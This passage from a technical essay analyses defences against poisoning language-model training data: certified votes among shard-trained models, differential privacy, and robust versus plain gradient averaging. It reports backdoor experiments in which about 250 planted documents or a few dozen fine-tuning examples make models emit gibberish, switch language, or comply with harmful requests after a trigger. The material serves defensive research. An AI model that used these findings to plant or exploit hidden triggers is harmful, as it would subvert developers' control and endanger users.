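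The second experiment used preference data from Anthropic, split into 20 shards, to train three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With 20 shards, an ordinary vote can give a certificate against at most nine changed comparisons, however large the dataset. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Certified property | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
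| The same, with a run-off between the top two answers | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| First token cannot become the harmful one | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length with no possible change | about 6 tokens | 1–2 | under 1 |
| Average length before a harmful reply is possible | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 | 8–9 |

Another version certifies 100 prompts together and does much better, with a valid first token for at least 93 percent of them against nine changes. It assumes that the attacker has to spread those changes over the whole batch, but an attacker targeting one prompt can use all nine on it.

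Ghitu and Wicker also tried an actual attack, altering about 10 percent of the preference data so that adding "What do you think?" to a prompt would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. A single model trained on all the data mentioned the subject up to 48.9 percentage points more often than a model trained on clean data. For the vote of 20, the increase was at most 5.7 points. The vote did better in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature.

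No certificate explains this result, because 10 percent of the data is enough to poison every shard. Training length may partly explain it, since the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voters for only 250, giving each voter less opportunity to learn the backdoor. A single model trained for 250 steps would be a useful comparison.

### Shards of contributors

All of these certificates count examples, but an attacker may control a contributor who supplies many. If a heating site has 200 pages and the developer assigns them to 100 shards at random, the site reaches about 87 shards, so a certificate against nine or even 40 changes offers little protection.

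Assigning shards by contributor solves this. Levine and Feizi allow any fixed assignment rule that depends only on the example, and the example can include the name of the site or rater. All of one contributor's data then go into one shard, so k contributors can change at most k votes, however much they write. Replacing all of a contributor's data also counts as one change instead of two. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar, earlier defence for distributed training, which trains hundreds of models on different subsets of users and takes a vote among their outputs.

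Sharding by contributor makes the models differ more, because each one learns from fewer people. It also makes the shards uneven. Wikipedia supplied 4 percent of PaLM's training text, while an average shard out of 500 would hold 0.2 percent. If Wikipedia counted as one contributor, one model would learn from all of it and the other 499 from none. The developer could instead treat each Wikipedia editor as a contributor, but would then have to tell real editors from fake ones.

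### What pretraining would require

To avoid relying on a clean base model, a developer would have to pretrain each voting model separately. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents and trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens. Dividing that many tokens among models to certify an answer against 250 contributors would require at least 501 models, each trained on about 520 million tokens, and all 501 would have to agree. If only three quarters agreed and the rest chose the same other answer, the developer would need 1,002 models, each trained on about 260 million tokens.

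Those experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 520 million tokens are enough for a model of only 26 million parameters, while the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion. Training 501 models this way would not be expensive, but they would be very weak.

More data would help if the number of poisoned contributors stayed the same. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text among 501 models would give each about 12 billion tokens, enough to train a model with around 600 million parameters.

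But if the attacker controls a fixed fraction ε of contributors, more data doesn't help. The number of shards must exceed 2ε times the number of contributors, so the average shard holds fewer than 1/(2ε) contributors. When ε is 1 percent, the average model learns from fewer than 50 contributors, even if there are a billion in total. A model trained on 50 websites may know a narrow subject such as heating well, but it would be a poor general assistant.

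### Differential privacy limits each contributor's influence

Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee with only one model. It was originally designed to stop a trained model from revealing anyone's data, and it does this by making the result of training nearly independent of each person's contribution. This also limits what a malicious contributor can achieve.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in the data of one contributor. Training involves some random noise, so each dataset gives a range of possible models. Training is differentially private at the level of contributors if, for every set E of possible models,

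P(training on D gives a model in E) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P(training on D′ gives a model in E) + δ.

ε_DP is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the corrupted fraction ε, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Let E be the set of models that recommend capping the relief valve whenever the prompt contains "winter protocol nine". If ε_DP is 0.1 and δ is negligible, one malicious contributor can increase the probability that training produces such a model by at most about 11 percent of its original value.

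When k contributors collude, we can change their data one contributor at a time and apply the definition at each step. Let p₀ be the probability of a model in E without any of the poison. After one change the probability is at most e^(ε_DP) × p₀ + δ. The second change multiplies this by e^(ε_DP) and adds another δ, and so on. After k changes, the probability is at most

e^(k × ε_DP) × p₀ + δ × (e^(k × ε_DP) − 1) / (e^(ε_DP) − 1).

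The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with k. With ε_DP = 2, one contributor can multiply the probability by up to 7.4, five by about 22,000, and ten by about 485 million. To keep the factor below 10 for 250 contributors, ε_DP would have to be about 0.009.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) used the same step-by-step argument to bound an attacker's success. The paper's attacks did less damage than the bound permits, so the actual protection may be stronger than the bound guarantees, or more damaging attacks may exist.

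Xie and colleagues derive a certificate for a single answer. Suppose that, averaged over the randomness of training, the model gives the leading answer a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. When δ is negligible, the answer is safe from any k contributors with

k < ln(0.9/0.1) / (2 × ε_DP).

The 2 is there because the attacker can both lower the first probability and raise the second. The certificate covers ten contributors when ε_DP is 0.1 and none when ε_DP is 2. Estimating the two averages also takes several training runs, which partly removes the advantage of having a single model.

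In the experiments, moderate privacy gave the best certificates, because too much noise lowered the model's confidence in its answers. The models also tolerated fewer malicious contributors as the honest contributors became more varied, as happens in a vote among shards.

Recent work has tightened these certificates. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole trade-off between ε_DP and δ instead of one pair of values, and tests the result on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows many combinations of noise and random subsets of the data, but only for classification.

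### The cost of the noise

The usual way to train privately is to clip each contributor's gradient to a maximum length C and add random noise to the sum. The noise must go into every coordinate, which is a well-known difficulty.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote a theorem to show that no method can avoid this cost. If N contributors each send a vector of d coordinates and length at most Δ, the expected squared error of any private estimate of the mean is, for some input, at least of order

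c × dΔ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴),

where c depends on ε_DP and δ and does not shrink as the privacy requirement gets stricter. They assume that Δ grows like √d, which makes the bound about d²/N² apart from c and the logarithms, and conclude that N must be far larger than d. With trillions of parameters, this is impossible.

But the error matters only relative to the length of the vectors. Dividing by Δ² and taking the square root gives a relative error of about √d/N, again ignoring c and the logarithms. For ten billion parameters and a million contributors this is 0.1, and the logarithms reduce it to about 0.0002. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out private training with a loose budget, even when N is much smaller than d.

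Protecting against many colluding contributors is much harder. With the usual method, the noise in the average has a length of order C√d / (N × ε_DP) at each step. Tolerating k colluders requires an ε_DP of about 1/k, which raises the noise to about (k/N) × √d × C, or ε√d × C. The error of the coordinate-wise median has the same factor ε√d. With 1 percent of contributors poisoned and ten billion parameters, the noise is about 1,000 times C.

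Clipping alone limits the attacker's shift to 0.02 × C. The noise vector is much longer than this because the attacker can choose any direction, so the developer has to add enough noise to hide a shift of roughly that size in each of the ten billion dimensions.

### Privately trained language models

The main example of private pretraining is *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google model with a billion parameters. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as the earlier, non-private Gemma 2. At its release, it was the largest openly available language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy budget was ε_DP ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

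| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google reports that VaultGemma performs at roughly the level of non-private models from five years earlier. To test for memorised text, Google prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training samples. It found none that VaultGemma continued from memory, while the other Gemma models continued some.

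Private models have particular difficulty learning facts that few people mention. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than the model. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7 percent of the model's claims about those products were supported by the source article. With ε_DP = 8 the figure was 31.6 percent, no better than the 32.9 percent before fine-tuning. They also found that a fact has to occur several times in the training data before a private model learns it, and that with strict privacy budgets even many repetitions were not enough.

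VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each contributor, and one long article can fill several sequences. The training data also include some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. With ε_DP = 2, seven copies already weaken the guarantee to a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. El-Mhamdi and colleagues made the same objection to earlier private models.

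The δ term also limits how many poisoned sequences the guarantee can cover. If a backdoor could never appear without poison (p₀ = 0), the formula for k colluders bounds its probability at 46 percent with 12 poisoned sequences. With 13, about 13,000 tokens out of 13 trillion, the bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. More careful accounting could raise the number of sequences covered, but it would have to rise about twentyfold to reach 250.

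Limiting the influence of each contributor, instead of each sequence, would require very large batches of contributors. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences, and the noise in each batch's average gradient was about 4 percent of the clipping length. If the same total noise were added to a batch of 1,000 contributors, the noise in the average would be 19 times the clipping length.

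Private fine-tuning is more common. Google has used it on models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for it. The loss of accuracy can still be large. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with a billion parameters sorted news articles by topic with 90 percent accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77 percent after private fine-tuning with ε_DP = 8. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 80 to 48 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Like the vote among fine-tuned models, private fine-tuning does not protect against poison in the pretraining data.

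## Is poisoned data as powerful as a malicious gradient?

Voting among many models and private training both make a general-purpose model much less capable, so its developer would still want a bound on ordinary training. The bounds for Byzantine-tolerant training cover an attacker who can send any vector at every step, but someone who plants web pages can only supply text. If text can do much less damage than arbitrary vectors, these bounds are too pessimistic, and the impossibility results might not apply to a corpus.

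The main impossibility results carry over to poisoned data, because the attackers in them submit data that an honest contributor might have submitted. But poisoned data often can't pull a model as far as an arbitrary gradient can, and when it can't, a plain average sometimes does better than a robust rule.

### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

For some simple models, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that the two attackers are equally powerful. Their setting is personalised learning, in which each contributor n has a personal model θₙ and everyone shares a common model ρ. Training minimises the sum, over all contributors, of

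(loss of θₙ on the data of contributor n) + λ‖ρ − θₙ‖².

The second term keeps the personal models close to the common one. When λ is very large, all the models coincide, and the procedure becomes ordinary training of a single model. At each step, contributor n sends the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ), which pulls the common model towards that contributor's personal model.

According to the theorem, an attacker can steer the common model to a chosen target by sending gradients if and only if some fabricated dataset brings the model arbitrarily close to that target. One direction is easy to prove, because an attacker who sends gradients can copy those that a poisoned dataset would produce. Proving the other direction takes two steps.

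Suppose the model has one parameter, λ is ½, and 99 honest contributors have so much data that their personal models stay at 0. An attacker wants the common model to end at 1. When the common model is at 1, each honest contributor sends a gradient of 1 − 0 = 1, so the attacker has to send −99 to keep it there. An honest contributor with personal model θ would send 1 − θ, which equals −99 when θ = 100.

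Next, the attacker needs data that will train their personal model to 100. They draw random inputs x and label each one 100x, as an honest person who believed in that model would. With enough examples, the personal model is very near 100, which puts the common model very near (99 × 0 + 100)/100 = 1.

This construction relies on several assumptions:

- The losses are convex, so a point where the total gradient is zero is a global minimum. Training on the fabricated data therefore ends where the gradient attack ended.
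- A contributor who supplies enough data consistent with some model gets that personal model, whatever the others submit. The paper proves this for linear and logistic regression.
- The learning rate is constant, and the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed vector.

The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker needs. In linear regression one example is enough, much as in Hoang's attack on undefended training. But with N contributors, that example's feature vector must have a length of order N and its label a size of order N², which a simple outlier check would catch. The attacker can avoid this by submitting about N² examples of ordinary size, which is on the order of a million examples for 1,000 contributors and 10¹² for a million.

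In a test on handwritten digits, an attacker needed far less data. Ten honest contributors had 6,000 images each, and an eleventh submitted 2,000 fabricated ones to make the shared model read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with about 3 percent of the data, although the attacker was 9 percent of the contributors. But the fabricated images contained impossible pixel values. With valid values, an attacker facing only two honest contributors needed around 100,000 images. To save time, both tests also started training close to the model the attacker wanted.

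Under the theorem, the two attackers are equally powerful, but they may both fail. The theorem also holds for the unsquared penalty λ‖ρ − θₙ‖, which limits each contributor's pull to λ. In the digit experiments, a direct gradient attack took over the common model under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared one.

Because of the equivalence, known impossibility results for gradient attacks also apply to poisoned data. If f of N contributors are poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee an error below f/(N − f) times the largest distance between two honest contributors' preferred models. When 1 percent of contributors are poisoned, the limit is about a hundredth of that distance.

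### What changes with text and neural networks

In linear regression, an attacker can choose the features freely, and therefore the gradient, but an attacker writing text for a language model can only choose tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible documents of 1,000 tokens. Ten billion parameters allow about 10^3,000,000,000 combinations of plus and minus signs, so for almost every gradient vector, no such document produces a gradient with even the right signs. But an attacker doesn't need an exact match. It may be enough for the gradients of many documents to share a small component in a useful direction, and counting documents does not rule that out.

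Neural networks also break the convexity assumption. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so a contributor has no single preferred model for training to recover, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out. An attacker might find data that would hold a network at a chosen set of parameters, but training may never reach them. The theorem also describes where the parameters finally settle, and pretraining normally stops long before then.

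Clipping causes a different problem. The sum of clipped gradients is generally not the gradient of any loss function, so the proof can't identify the final model as a minimum. But clipping restricts someone who sends gradients just as much as someone who sends text, so this gap in the proof doesn't show that poisoners are weaker.

The theory comes closest to describing a language model when a developer trains only the last layer, which is a linear classifier over tokens. The attacker would then need text whose internal representation is close to a chosen vector. The paper includes such an attack on the last layer of an image network, but the attacker submitted the internal vectors directly instead of images, which the paper acknowledges is not quite data poisoning.

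Boudou and colleagues also object that the 2022 proof covers only plain averaging and so doesn't apply to training with robust aggregation rules. The unsquared penalty is a partial exception, because it limits each contributor's influence much as the geometric median does.

### The worst case needs only ordinary data

A later result covers robust rules and does not depend on converting gradients into data. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) concluded that protection against Byzantine participants is not "an overkill" when attackers can only poison data, at least for losses where every point with zero gradient is a best possible model. This class includes some non-convex losses, but probably not those of language models.

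Their argument compares the least damage that poisoned data can be held to with the most damage that Byzantine participants can do to a good defence. With f of n contributors poisoned, every algorithm of the usual kind must in the worst case leave an excess honest loss of order

(f/n) × G²/μ,

where G² is the ceiling on heterogeneity and μ is the curvature. Training with momentum and the trimmed mean achieves the same order even against Byzantine participants, provided the loss is well conditioned and f is not too close to n/2. Knowing that the attackers can only supply data therefore improves the best worst-case guarantee by no more than a constant factor.

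The constant can still be large. With ten poisoned contributors among 1,000, the lower limit is 0.0025 × G²/μ and the proven upper limit is about 0.28 × G²/μ, more than 100 times as much.

The proof again compares two situations that look the same, using only submissions that honest data could produce. Take G = μ = 1, and suppose 990 contributors submit the number 0 and ten submit about 20. The loss of a model θ on a number x is ¼(θ − x)². The best model is 0 if the ten are poisoned, and about 0.2 if they are honest and ten of the others are poisoned. Any choice of θ therefore has an excess loss of at least about 0.0025 in one of the situations.

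The trimmed mean returns 0 here and the plain average returns 0.2, so each is right in one situation and has an excess loss of 0.01 in the other. The trimmed mean is better only against more extreme values.

Poisoned data also slow training. When gradients are noisy, the number of steps needed to average out the noise grows in proportion to 1 + f, where f is the number of poisoned contributors, so ten of them can multiply that number of steps by about eleven.

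Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider the case where b of every contributor's m examples are corrupt. This adds an error of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one contributor's data. They conclude that an attacker who controls 1 percent of contributors does more harm than one who controls 1 percent of everyone's examples. But this is true only if contributors differ more from one another than examples from the same contributor do, which is doubtful for short texts. The paper covers only attacks that aim to raise honest loss, so its optimality result doesn't extend to backdoors.

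### Sensitivity to a single example

Those results are about how well training fits the honest data. Boudou and colleagues used a property called stability to study performance on new data, and found a difference between the two attackers.

A training algorithm is stable if changing one honest example in the training data can only slightly change the model's loss on any test example. The largest possible change in loss also limits the expected gap between the honest loss on the training data and on new data from the same contributors.

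Attackers can make training less stable. If each of n contributors has m examples and f are malicious, then for convex losses the instability is a common factor times

1/((n − f)m) + an extra term due to the attack.

The common factor grows with the number of steps, the learning rate and the square of the maximum gradient length. The table gives the order of the extra term for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging.

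| Malicious contributors | Poisoned data | Byzantine participants |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n/3 | f/(n − f) | at most √(f/(n − f)) |
| From n/3 to somewhat below n/2 | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − f)) |
| Close to n/2 | f/(n − f) | at least √(f/(n − 2f)) |

A small example shows how poisoned data can have this effect. Three contributors send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and the rule averages the two that are closest together, 0 and 0.99. Changing one training example moves the first gradient from 0 to −0.02. The closest pair is now −0.02 and −1, so training moves in the opposite direction. In general, one changed training example can make the rule swap up to f of the n − f contributors it averages, which is where f/(n − f) comes from.

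Byzantine participants can do more than poisoners because they can send gradients longer than any dataset can produce and can react to what they see. Suppose two honest contributors send +1 and −1, and no dataset can give a gradient longer than 1. A Byzantine participant sends 2. The rule averages the closest pair, 1 and 2, and returns 1.5, which is more than any honest gradient. If the participant notices that one honest example has changed, it can send an enormous value instead. The rule discards that value and returns roughly the honest average of 0. A poisoner cannot switch like this because its dataset is fixed before training.

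With ten malicious contributors among 1,000, f/(n − f) is 0.010 and its square root is 0.10. If each contributor has 200 examples, the term without an attack is 0.000005. Poisoned data can therefore increase the instability about 2,000 times, and Byzantine participants can increase it up to ten times as much as poisoned data can.

But this tenfold gap is only an upper limit. The proof that Byzantine participants can reach the square root applies only when at least a third of participants are malicious. Below a third, the paper proves only that they can cause instability of order f/(n − 2f), which at 1 percent is also 0.010, and conjectures that they can cause no more than that. In simulations with 15 participants, one to seven of them malicious, the Byzantine attack always did more damage than the worst possible poisoning. But the simulations can't show whether the advantage at small fractions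 is a constant factor or grows as the fraction shrinks.

For non-convex losses there are only upper limits, and they are weaker. For one natural choice of learning rate, they depend on the square roots of the terms above. At 1 percent, those square roots are about 0.10 for poisoned data and 0.32 for Byzantine participants.

Boudou and colleagues recommend cryptographic proofs that each participant computed its gradients from a dataset it committed to in advance. With these proofs, a Byzantine participant could still poison its data but could not submit arbitrary gradients. A developer who collects text and trains in-house already has that protection, because the developer computes all the gradients.

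### When plain averaging beats robust rules

The limited length of gradients from real data matters even more for the choice of aggregation rule. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied attackers who can change only the labels of their examples, such as someone who marks spam as legitimate email. Two constants determine the result:

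- ξ is the largest distance between any honest contributor's gradient and the honest average. It measures heterogeneity, but by the most unusual contributor, where G uses an average over all of them.
- A is the largest distance between any poisoned contributor's gradient and the honest average. It measures how much disturbance one attacker can cause.

A has no limit for Byzantine participants, but in many models it is finite if attackers can change only labels. In a linear classifier, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Those differences lie between −1 and 1, which limits how much a false label can increase the gradient's size. Peng and colleagues prove upper limits of the same form for A and ξ. If each honest contributor has examples of only one class, and the poisoned contributors' features are of similar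 size, A is at most of the same order as ξ.

A plain average moves by at most εA, where ε is the fraction of poisoned contributors. A robust rule has an error proportional to ξ, because it may discard or shrink honest gradients that look unusual. The table shows the error that remains after long training, measured as the squared length of the average honest gradient. Values are in units of ξ², with constants omitted and A set equal to ξ. FABA repeatedly removes the vector furthest from the current average.

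| Rule | Order of error | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | ε²A² | 0.00010 | 0.010 |
| Trimmed mean | ε²ξ²/(1 − 2ε)² | 0.00010 | 0.016 |
| FABA | ε²ξ²/(1 − 3ε)² | 0.00011 | 0.020 |
| Clipping around a running estimate | εξ² | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Best possible | ε² × the smaller of A² and ξ² | 0.00010 | 0.010 |

When 1 percent of contributors are poisoned, three of the rules look equally good if part of the trimmed mean's bound is left out. Its full bound also includes a constant of 9 and a factor equal to the number of dimensions or the number of honest contributors, whichever is smaller. With 990 honest contributors and a large model, these raise the bound from 0.0001 to about 0.9.

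In the experiments, one of ten participants poisoned its data by replacing each label b with either 9 − b or the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. The models were a linear classifier and a small neural network for handwritten digits, and a convolutional network for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

When each participant held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate rule for all three models, and A and ξ were close, as the theory predicts. The trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. No rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack. This split of the data is extreme, because a rule that ignores one honest participant also ignores every example of a digit.

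When all participants had similar data, the result for the linear classifier reversed, and the plain average was clearly the least accurate. For the neural networks, nearly every rule did well. When participants' data differed moderately, FABA and LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, did best on the linear classifier, while the plain average was among the best on CIFAR-10. A further test used six levels of heterogeneity and six shares of false labels. The plain average did best only at the two highest levels of heterogeneity, and at the lower of these only if some labels remained correct.

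### Choosing a rule for a corpus

This result and the 2024 conclusion that Byzantine-robust training is optimal against poisoning rest on different assumptions, so they need not conflict. Farhadkhani and colleagues let poisoned data lie arbitrarily far from honest data, while Peng and colleagues assume a limit A on how far a poisoned gradient can be from the honest average. For a corpus, the choice depends on how A compares with ξ.

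Someone who writes a web page has more freedom than someone who can only change labels, because in language modelling the preceding text is the input and the next token is the label, and the writer chooses both. The last layer's gradient is still limited, because most language models rescale that layer's input vector to a roughly fixed length. Gradients in earlier layers may be much larger, so the developer would have to check them or impose a limit.

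Measurements by Aach and colleagues suggest that a typical document's gradient late in training is about 32 times as long as the average gradient. If the developer limits every document's gradient to that length, and 1 percent of documents are poisoned, the poisoned documents can move a plain average by at most about 0.32 times the length of the average gradient. This is close to the unavoidable error in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' Theorem 2.

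For a large, varied corpus, a sensible default would be to limit the length of each document's gradient and then take a plain average. This takes far less computation than comparing contributors' gradients, and it keeps unusual honest text. The limit should be high enough that it rarely affects honest documents, since clipping can go wrong when it shortens most of them, as Hoang's result shows. A robust rule is more useful when honest contributors are similar, as they might be in a narrow fine-tuning dataset with a single format. In that case ξ is small, and a poisoned gradient of ordinary length may still be far from the rest.

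A developer can estimate both constants before deciding. Estimating ξ requires computing one gradient for each contributor in a sample of trusted contributors. To estimate A, the developer can write some poisoned documents and measure how far their gradients are from the honest average, although a determined attacker may find documents whose gradients are further from it.

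## Does a small shift in the average mean little damage?

If a developer limits the length of every document's gradient and then takes a plain average, a few poisoned documents can move that average only slightly. This may not protect the model, because researchers have planted backdoors in large models with so little text that the average hardly moves.

### 250 documents at every size

In 2025 Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and at that ratio the largest models trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text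 and number of poisoned documents, and they ran each one three times.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

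The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 in every model by the end of training, and charts published by Anthropic show it ending at about 240 in the smallest model and 400 or more in the others. In all the models, the backdoor appeared after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text came with them.

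Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In one test, they took copies from a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from very near the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. All three copies learned the backdoor within four batches, or about 4,100 examples, so the clean text they had already trained on made no visible difference.

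Packing poison this densely is inefficient. The attack took more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to train on poison in a certain number of separate steps, so putting many poisoned examples in one step partly wastes them. This inefficiency does little to protect a developer, because shuffling a web corpus spreads the poison thinly.

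The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. By the formula they fitted to the results, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80 percent success rate in a dataset of 1,000 examples, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 percent success at each of three dataset sizes in the same range.

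These backdoors can fade with further training. In Pythia, training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But a developer would have to guess the hidden behaviour to write such examples. The 72 models trained from scratch had no later training of this kind, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents would affect a finished product.

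An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus, which Anthropic considers harder than writing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines one route, in which outsiders add text to other people's web pages.

### How far 250 documents move the average

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. That was 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. If ε is this fraction, √ε is about 0.0013, and a good robust estimator would have an error of order 0.0013σ, where σ is the standard deviation of honest gradients in the direction where they vary most. With 1 percent poisoned, the error was of order 0.1σ.

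A plain average does at least as well here. To move it by 0.0013σ, the poisoned gradients would have to average almost 800σ from the honest mean. If the developer clips every gradient to a length of 100σ, the poison can move the average by at most

2 × 0.0000016 × 100σ ≈ 0.0003σ,

which is about a quarter of the robust estimator's error.

Developers normally clip a batch's average gradient, not each document's gradient, so these experiments did not test this defence directly. But a distance of 800σ would require either poisoned gradients far longer than honest ones, or honest gradients that vary about equally in hundreds of thousands of directions. Existing measurements suggest far fewer directions. The poison therefore probably moved the average by less than a robust estimator's error bound, and the models still learned the backdoor.

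A toy model shows how a small shift in the average can do large damage. Suppose one parameter θ controls what the model writes after the trigger. It starts at 0, and the attacker wants it to be 1. Honest text never contains the trigger, so its gradient for θ is always zero. A poisoned document has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which pushes θ upwards by 1 − θ. If a fraction ε of the documents is poisoned, the average push is ε(1 − θ), which is never more than ε. But no honest gradient opposes it, so training keeps moving θ towards 1 however small ε is.

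A smaller ε only slows this down. If the learning rate is η, each batch has B documents, and no batch contains more than one poisoned document, then after k poisoned documents the distance still to go is about

e^(−ηk/B).

The amount of clean text does not appear in this formula, which may be part of the reason why the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share. The formula is only a rough guide, however. It implies that dividing the learning rate by 16 should multiply the number of poisoned examples needed by 16, but in Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo the number rose only from 20 to 90. In a real network, clean text also affects the parameters that store the backdoor, which is presumably why training on clean text weakens it.

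The toy model does not contradict the theorems about robust training. Their limits on excess loss have the curvature μ in the denominator, and the honest loss has no curvature in the direction of θ, so the theorems give no finite limit there. The relief-valve parameter in the heating example had a milder form of the same problem, because a few honest sites mentioned relief valves and so gave the honest loss a little curvature.

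### One batch at a time

The corrupted fraction can be much larger in a single training batch than in the whole corpus. If 250 poisoned documents are spread through 260 billion tokens, there is about one per billion tokens. With batches of 2 million tokens, the size used for Pythia, nearly all of the 124,000 or so training steps would contain no poison. In each of the other 250, the poisoned document would make up about 0.08 percent of the tokens, which is about 500 times the poisoned share of the whole corpus.

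Smaller batches make the share even larger. The table gives one poisoned example's share of its batch in three of Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the order of a robust estimator's error at that step.

| Experiment | Examples per batch | Share of one poisoned example | Order of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, continued pretraining | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.03σ |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 32 | 3% | 0.18σ |
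| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning to switch language | 1 | 100% | no guarantee |

If each batch contains one example, the attacker chooses the whole gradient at every poisoned step. No aggregation rule can help at that step, even if only 0.1 percent of the dataset is poisoned. Larger batches would dilute each poisoned example, but developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which would cancel some of the benefit.

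The optimiser can also increase the effect of rare poison. Most developers use a variant of Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. If a parameter seldom gets any gradient except from poisoned documents, this division can turn a small gradient into a fairly large update. A bound on the average gradient does not account for this.

### Why a guarantee on honest loss cannot exclude a backdoor

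Many of the theorems bound honest loss instead of the shift in the average. A bound on honest loss is closer to what a developer wants, but it has the same weakness.

Take a clean model and a backdoored one that behave identically unless the trigger is present. Suppose the trigger affects a share q of the predictions on honest text, and that the loss on any prediction lies between 0 and M. On the remaining share, 1 − q, the two models have the same loss. On the affected share, their losses differ by at most M. Therefore

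|honest loss of the backdoored model − honest loss of the clean model| ≤ q × M.

For the gibberish backdoor, we can estimate M. A model that gives equal probability to each of 200,000 tokens has a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12.2, on every token. (In theory the loss has no maximum, because a model could give the correct token a probability of nearly zero.) If honest text contained the trigger once per billion tokens, and each occurrence spoiled the next 500 predictions, q would be 0.0000005 and the difference in honest loss would be at most about 0.000006. A guarantee that honest loss is within 0.01 of the best possible is too loose to distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one.

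An invented phrase such as "winter protocol nine" does not occur in honest text, so q is zero and the two models have exactly the same honest loss. No guarantee about honest loss, however tight, can therefore exclude the backdoor. A guarantee that the average honest gradient is close to zero doesn't help either. If the clean model is at a minimum of the honest loss, the backdoored model is too, because it has the same loss, and the gradient is zero at both. Only a guarantee about the output, such as a certificate from a vote among models, applies to the triggered prompt.

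Real backdoored models come close to the assumption that behaviour is otherwise identical. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. In the 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the number of poisoned examples again mattered, not their share. Four runs whose training loss differed by at most 0.007 had success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 percent.

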